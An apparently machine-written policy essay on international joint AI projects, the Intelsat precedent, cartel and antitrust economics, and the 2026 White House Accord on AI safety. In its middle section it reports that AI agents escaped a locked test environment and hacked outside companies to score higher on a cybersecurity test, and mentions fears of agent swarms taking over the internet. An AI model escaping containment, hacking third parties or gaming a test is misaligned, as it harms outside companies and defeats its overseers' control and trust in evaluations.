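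The allies had also won a promise to renegotiate. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40 per cent of the votes, COMSAT gradually handed over management, and members could set up separate systems. National satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it. Fibre-optic cables then took much of its telephone traffic, and the end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for American support. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

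Intelsat lasted 37 years as a consortium of governments, and for more than a decade it was close to a monopoly. The United States, its strongest member, gave up control gradually and by agreement, and no sudden departure destroyed the consortium. Intelsat is probably the most encouraging precedent for a joint AI project. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to fade, and was willing to give up later influence in exchange for control of the early choices. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing might not accept this trade. Advanced AI might also help its owner design the next system or disarm its rivals, which a satellite network doesn't do.

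### Three designs for AI

Three proposals for joint AI projects give their strongest member different amounts of control.

| Design | Who trains the models | Who decides | Position of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Companies under contract | The United States on most matters; allies can block some | Benefits if they stop frontier training |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Governments and companies together | The United States, after consulting allies | Rival states cannot buy the best chips |
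| Shared training project | One central project | Depends on its charter | Several companies adapt and sell the models |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled partly on Intelsat. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The paper's author favours the idea only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such an institution would be.

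### What would keep the strongest partner in

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the shares, a simple majority on most decisions and half of the data centres. Its partners would contribute money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a rival project. These threats would matter more if American leaders believed that superintelligence was near.

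But these threats weaken over time. According to Forethought's earlier report, the United States would depend less on its allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. Britain lost its bargaining power in the same way, once the Americans had absorbed its early research and could manage without British help.

Forethought proposes giving every founding government access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Neither safeguard is reliable against a government that controls the building. It could disable a switch on its own territory, and it might be able to copy a model while it runs, since models normally have to be decrypted to run. If any single founder could shut everything down, that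 founder, or anyone who infiltrated its government, could also use the switches for blackmail.

After its pilot project, Belfield's partnership would decide every year or two whether to buy the next generation of chips. This resembles a repeated game, because a partner that left would lose the others' contributions to every later round. As in a repeated game, that deterrent stops working if one round is decisive.

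In the partnership Belfield describes, allies would have no formal votes but could object or leave. He thinks they might gain influence if they could credibly threaten to start their own project, combining European money with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking. He concedes that this threat is weakened by the East Asian allies' reliance on the United States to defend them against China. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared costs and accepted that the United States would have first access. Countries that disliked those terms could buy another fighter, but the AI partnership would eventually aim to absorb the other developers.

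The strongest partner in the shared training project is a company. In the earlier example, training costs $10 billion a year. Five companies sharing the expense would pay $2 billion each, so one that left to train its own model would pay an extra $8 billion a year. Four of them might be glad to stay, but the leader would leave if having a better model than the others was worth more than $8 billion a year to it. Leading developers have had little trouble raising money, so a government would probably have to forbid separate training to keep the project together.

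### What would keep outsiders from racing

Under Forethought's plan, countries that verifiably stayed below a training limit, initially 10²⁷ calculations per model, would be in good standing. They would share 10 per cent of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. They would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would bar countries that broke the limit from AI-related trade. This reverses the cartel's problem, because an outsider that kept training past the limit would lose the benefits.

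Small countries would have good reason to join, but China would be harder to persuade. Forethought would invite it to join as an ordinary member and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. China would still be giving up developers only a few months behind the leaders, in return for benefits that an American-led organisation could withdraw. The project's larger training runs might also convince Chinese leaders that they had to speed up. The plan accepts earlier AGI in exchange for a project with enough of a lead to stop and start development, but that trade fails if China keeps pace.

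Belfield would exclude rival states because of the risk of theft, and would keep restricting their access to advanced chips. He hopes to reassure them through monitoring. It would be hard for several governments in a joint project to plan a surprise attack secretly, and they could give rivals edited safety assessments of the project's training runs. These measures might calm fears of a sudden attack, but they offer nothing to a rival that objects to falling permanently behind.

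More members could also mean more leaks. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading if the project were multinational. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Manhattan Project with the British mission, spied for the Soviet Union, although Americans did too. Shared training within the West would not slow China, and would concentrate the most valuable secrets in one place.

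### What would stop the project becoming a monopoly

Forethought's project is meant to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so that it can slow down without being overtaken. To keep any one country from controlling that monopoly, major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five other founders to agree.

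The second condition, the founders' separate consent, matters because the United States could come to hold two-thirds of the votes alone. If every share carried a vote, it would need almost 15 percentage points from others. But companies may buy shares without votes, and if they bought all 23 per cent on offer to new investors that way, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the share of votes, so a final version would have to restore the founders' consent.

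The timing of the renegotiation is another weak point. The founding terms would be temporary, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated when the American lead was shrinking, so the other members gained. After AGI, the strongest partner might be stronger than ever, particularly if the project had become a de facto world government. The allies would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI, while the United States still needed them.

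Belfield's partnership would get the best chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, which would let it absorb other developers. He accepts that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and relies on Congress and the courts to prevent abuse. He mainly defends the plan by arguing that rising costs were already concentrating development among very few developers. But as long as several companies can still pay for frontier training, as they could in December 2026, the partnership would remove competitors that could have survived.

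The shared training project would stay out of the market to limit its own power. It could not sell products or spend monopoly profits on lobbying. But it would also develop AI systems for research, and could use them to get further ahead of the companies that sold its models. Those companies would gradually lose the staff and experience to train frontier models. After a few years, a government that wanted to end the arrangement might find that nobody else could take over the work.

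One way to keep other developers capable is to restrict them less. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies could then keep training advanced models of their own, which might also make them less hostile to a joint project. The proposal's author is unsure that such selective limits are technically feasible, and the doubt is serious because a model that is very good at programming and mathematics already has many of the skills of an AI researcher.

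## Government backing and the 2026 attempt to slow down together

Members of a joint project lose something if they leave. The American companies that talked in 2026 about slowing down together had no common project, so their attempt depended on promises and on how far the government would back them. By December six companies had signed a list of safety duties alongside the president, but none had accepted a limit on how fast it developed AI.

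### From an employees' letter to a proposed speed limit

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for government action in June. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework, an approach the company called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

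On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The employees' letter came out a week later. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The endorsements required little of the companies, since the request was to the government.

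Amodei's essay of 12 September went further, and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last. First, Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators without anyone's permission, and it promised to do so. Second, limiting the rate of progress needed the other companies' cooperation and, for some kinds of coordination, government support. Third, an arrangement with authoritarian states needed diplomacy.

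The other leading companies responded within nine hours, according to Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Nobody had yet settled what "slow" meant. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use regulation to their own advantage.

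Amodei accepted that the American lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down. If Chinese developers advance at the old American pace, American companies can gain only as much time as their original lead, whatever speed they slow to. For example, if American companies are three months ahead and drop to half speed, Chinese developers catch up after six months. The Americans have by then made three months' progress, so they have gained three months for safety work. Public measures put the lead at between two and ten months, less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Chinese developers might also slow down if American companies released fewer models for them to learn from, but Amodei's second step probably can't achieve what he wants without his third.

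On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in the Buist case, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company must:

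- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord makes each company responsible for "its own technology". The signatories promise one another almost nothing beyond regular meetings to update safety standards, so a company that skipped its audit would break no promise to its rivals. The wording that Webindia123 quotes contains no penalties and no limit on speed, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that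 AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, did not sign.

Trump also created an AI task force. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but the announcement did not mention the pace of development. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an early account, suggests that officials wanted to limit regulation.

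In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three of them dealt with oversight: companies would assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The other two dealt with speed. One would set limits that keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and the other would pace frontier development as a whole. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, but a company can drop self-imposed limits at any time.

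The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first dates.

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for those controls and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

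These dates come from The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), which adds that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments remain voluntary. The companies will now deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, according to Paktechstan's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). This is more orderly than six separate conversations, but it gives the largest companies a shared voice that newcomers lack.

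### What each party gave up

| Party | What it gave up or promised | What it could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ongoing access for outside evaluators; the Accord's duties | Train and release at any speed |
| OpenAI | Temporary access for four outside assessors; the Accord's duties; a stock market listing in 2026 | Train and release at any speed |
| Google, Meta and SpaceX | The Accord's duties | Train and release at any speed |
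| Nvidia | The Accord's duties | Sell chips to any developer that export rules allow |
| American government | Nothing it could not take back | Legislate, restrict chips or drop the subject |

OpenAI's delayed listing looks like the most expensive item in the table. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not leave it short of money to race.

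An agreement to slow down has to make companies work more slowly, but these companies only gave up some privacy and took on some paperwork. Gan found that audits alone do little to slow a race.

### What a government can add

A government can punish cheating directly, so the companies no longer have to rely on the threat of a renewed race. In the earlier game, a developer gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If racing also brings an expected fine of more than 2, racing alone is worth less than 3 and racing together is worth less than 0. Each developer then does best by holding back whatever the other does, even in a single round. If the regulator catches only half of all cheating, the fine itself has to be more than 4.

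Existing fines are far too small to deter cheating on a common rule. In Gan's model, cheating gains a developer about 0.6 of the value of its business without the prize, so the expected penalty would have to be at least that large. SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion. If half of that reflected the hope of winning the prize, as in Gan's model, the expected penalty would have to be at least about $75 billion. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

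Gan's figures are illustrations, but the gap is so large that better figures would probably not close it. A fine also comes after the cheating, when the cheater may already have won. A regulator that could stop a training run, for instance by ordering cloud companies to withhold computing power, would deter cheating much better.

Governments can also bind companies that never agreed to anything. A federal statute would cover Amazon and every future American entrant, whereas the Accord covers only its six signatories. The international coffee agreement lasted longer than the producers' own cartels because importing countries helped enforce it. The US government could do something similar through its controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers without binding them.

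But government support is only as reliable as the government. An administration that sees AI mainly as a contest with China has little reason to enforce a limit that reduces the country's lead. A statute would be harder to abandon than the Accord, which the president can drop without anyone's approval, but officials can still choose not to enforce a statute.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

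The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification, and they weigh the benefits and harms of others. An agreement to slow AI development limits output, which courts treat harshly, but it also resembles a safety standard, which they often allow.

A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend themselves by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Cooperation in a good cause can also hide collusion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having agreed, since 1953, to hold back pollution controls, under an arrangement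 they had presented as cooperation on clean air. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

Most of what the companies did in 2026 was still probably legal. Any company may slow down on its own. Since a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned together against truckers, competitors have also been free to lobby the government jointly, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. Amodei's essays and the replies to them were largely calls for government rules. The subscribers in the Buist case would need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar opinions. They would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which is hard because the companies kept releasing stronger models quickly.

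The legal risk grows once companies discuss how fast each will go. Regulators could issue guidance on which talks they would tolerate. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would be enough for companies to share safety research or agree on tests. It would not protect an agreement on speed, because customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their damages.

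The Defense Production Act is an option between antitrust guidance and a new exemption. The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow it get a defence against antitrust suits. Officials must attend the meetings and keep a record. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. No court has decided whether the act could cover an agreement to slow research.

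### How regulation can protect the companies it regulates

Stigler, who explained why cartel members cheat, also explained why industries seek government help. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hamper substitutes and, above all, keep out newcomers. He noted that the American airline regulator, created in 1938, had never allowed a new major airline to start.

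Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule transfers $10 billion a year from 100 million customers to four companies. Each customer loses $100 and hardly notices, while each company gains $2.5 billion and can afford to lobby heavily to keep the rule.

Licensing can keep out competitors without banning anyone. In the earlier example, a monopolist earns $9 billion before paying for training, while two rivals would earn $4 billion each. If training costs $3.7 billion, a second company can enter and keep $0.3 billion. If a licence costs every developer another $0.5 billion, the second company would lose $0.2 billion by entering, so it stays out. The remaining company also pays for the licence, but its profit is $4.8 billion instead of $0.3 billion. An incumbent may therefore welcome a rule that raises its own costs.

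Another risk of an antitrust waiver is that companies legally allowed to discuss the pace of research could easily drift into discussing prices, hiring or when to launch competing products. Secrecy and mutual suspicion usually make collusion on research difficult. A waiver with embedded evaluators would reduce both, which would make a slowdown verifiable but also make an ordinary cartel easier to run.

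### The critics and their answers

The political scientist Dave Karpf does not think the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, and METR has no similar backing.

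Karpf's strongest point is about penalties, and Amodei concedes much of it in his November proposals by asking for legislation. The point about motive matters less than whether the rule would bind the leader and its rivals equally. A leader that wants its rivals to slow down may be acting from self-interest, but the rivals would still benefit from the rule if it bound the leader too.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the big companies' request for an antitrust waiver "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure safety talks. Altman's company would also benefit from a waiver, so his remark that safety work did not need one gives their suspicion some support. But a binding agreement on speed is a different matter from safety work, and the Buist case shows that even public sympathy for such an agreement can land a company in court.

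Amodei's proposals count against the charge that he wants protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both. But Amodei also supports three bills meant to restrict China's access to chips, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors as well as protect national security.

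Mowshowitz, who favours slowing down, also criticised Amodei. He thought that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example required it to stay near the front, which encourages others to race too, and that its standards were still woefully inadequate.

### Evidence of company influence

Interviews with experts suggest that capture in AI policy more often leads to weak rules than to barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews in which experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The study records the experts' beliefs about influence and does not measure influence itself.

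The money has grown since then. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Political donations were larger. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman later signed the Accord for OpenAI. He also backed Leading the Future, a committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules.

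Anthropic has spent money in the opposite direction. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's own legislative proposals on model testing and job losses. Because leading companies are funding opposite policies, regulators have no single industry position to adopt. The simple version of Stigler's theory therefore fits poorly, since he had in mind an industry with a common interest.

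OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By July 2026 he was discussing a slowdown with the White House. His views may have changed because the technology did, particularly after the July break-in. But the capture theory would also predict that a company would ask for strict rules in principle and lighter ones in practice.

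A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, found that 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. Nine days after polling ended, the president and the companies signed an accord that did not slow it. This is consistent with capture, but it doesn't prove that the donations caused the result, because Trump's wish for American dominance in AI would also explain it.

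### Telling a common rule from protection for incumbents

A speed limit on AI development can preserve the leader's advantage or let followers catch up, depending on how it is written. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100 and a follower has 60. A rule that lets each add 10 a year keeps them 40 apart, which is what an incumbent would want. A rule that caps everyone at 110 this year slows the frontier just as much but lets the follower draw level. Such a cap also leads to closely matched rivals, and Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easiest between those. However, more companies would then have models near the dangerous level, and each would need inspection.

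| Feature | Common rule | Protection for incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The highest capability anyone may reach | Each company's growth from its present position |
| Who must comply | Anyone whose models pass a danger threshold | Everyone, at a cost only large companies can bear |
| Who gets permission | Anyone who passes a published test | A fixed number, or those the regulator prefers |
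| Penalty for a breach | More than the gain from cheating | A fine the leader can treat as an expense |
| Talks between companies | Limited to speed and safety, with officials present | Private, on anything the companies call safety |
| Effect on liability | None | Compliance shields companies from lawsuits |

The Accord neither restrains its signatories nor keeps anyone out, since any developer can hire an auditor and form a board committee. If Congress turned it into law, it could keep small companies out, because those duties would cost them a much larger share of their revenue than they would cost Google. A threshold based on the capability or size of a company's models would avoid this. If the duties applied only to companies near the frontier, they would cover fewer than a dozen.

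Amodei's proposals come closer to the first column, because they would leave companies liable for harm and let states go further. They would still need a cap on capability, a test that newcomers can pass and a penalty far above existing fines. Any antitrust waiver attached to them would be safer with an expiry date, because companies that wanted it renewed would have to show they had used it to slow down.
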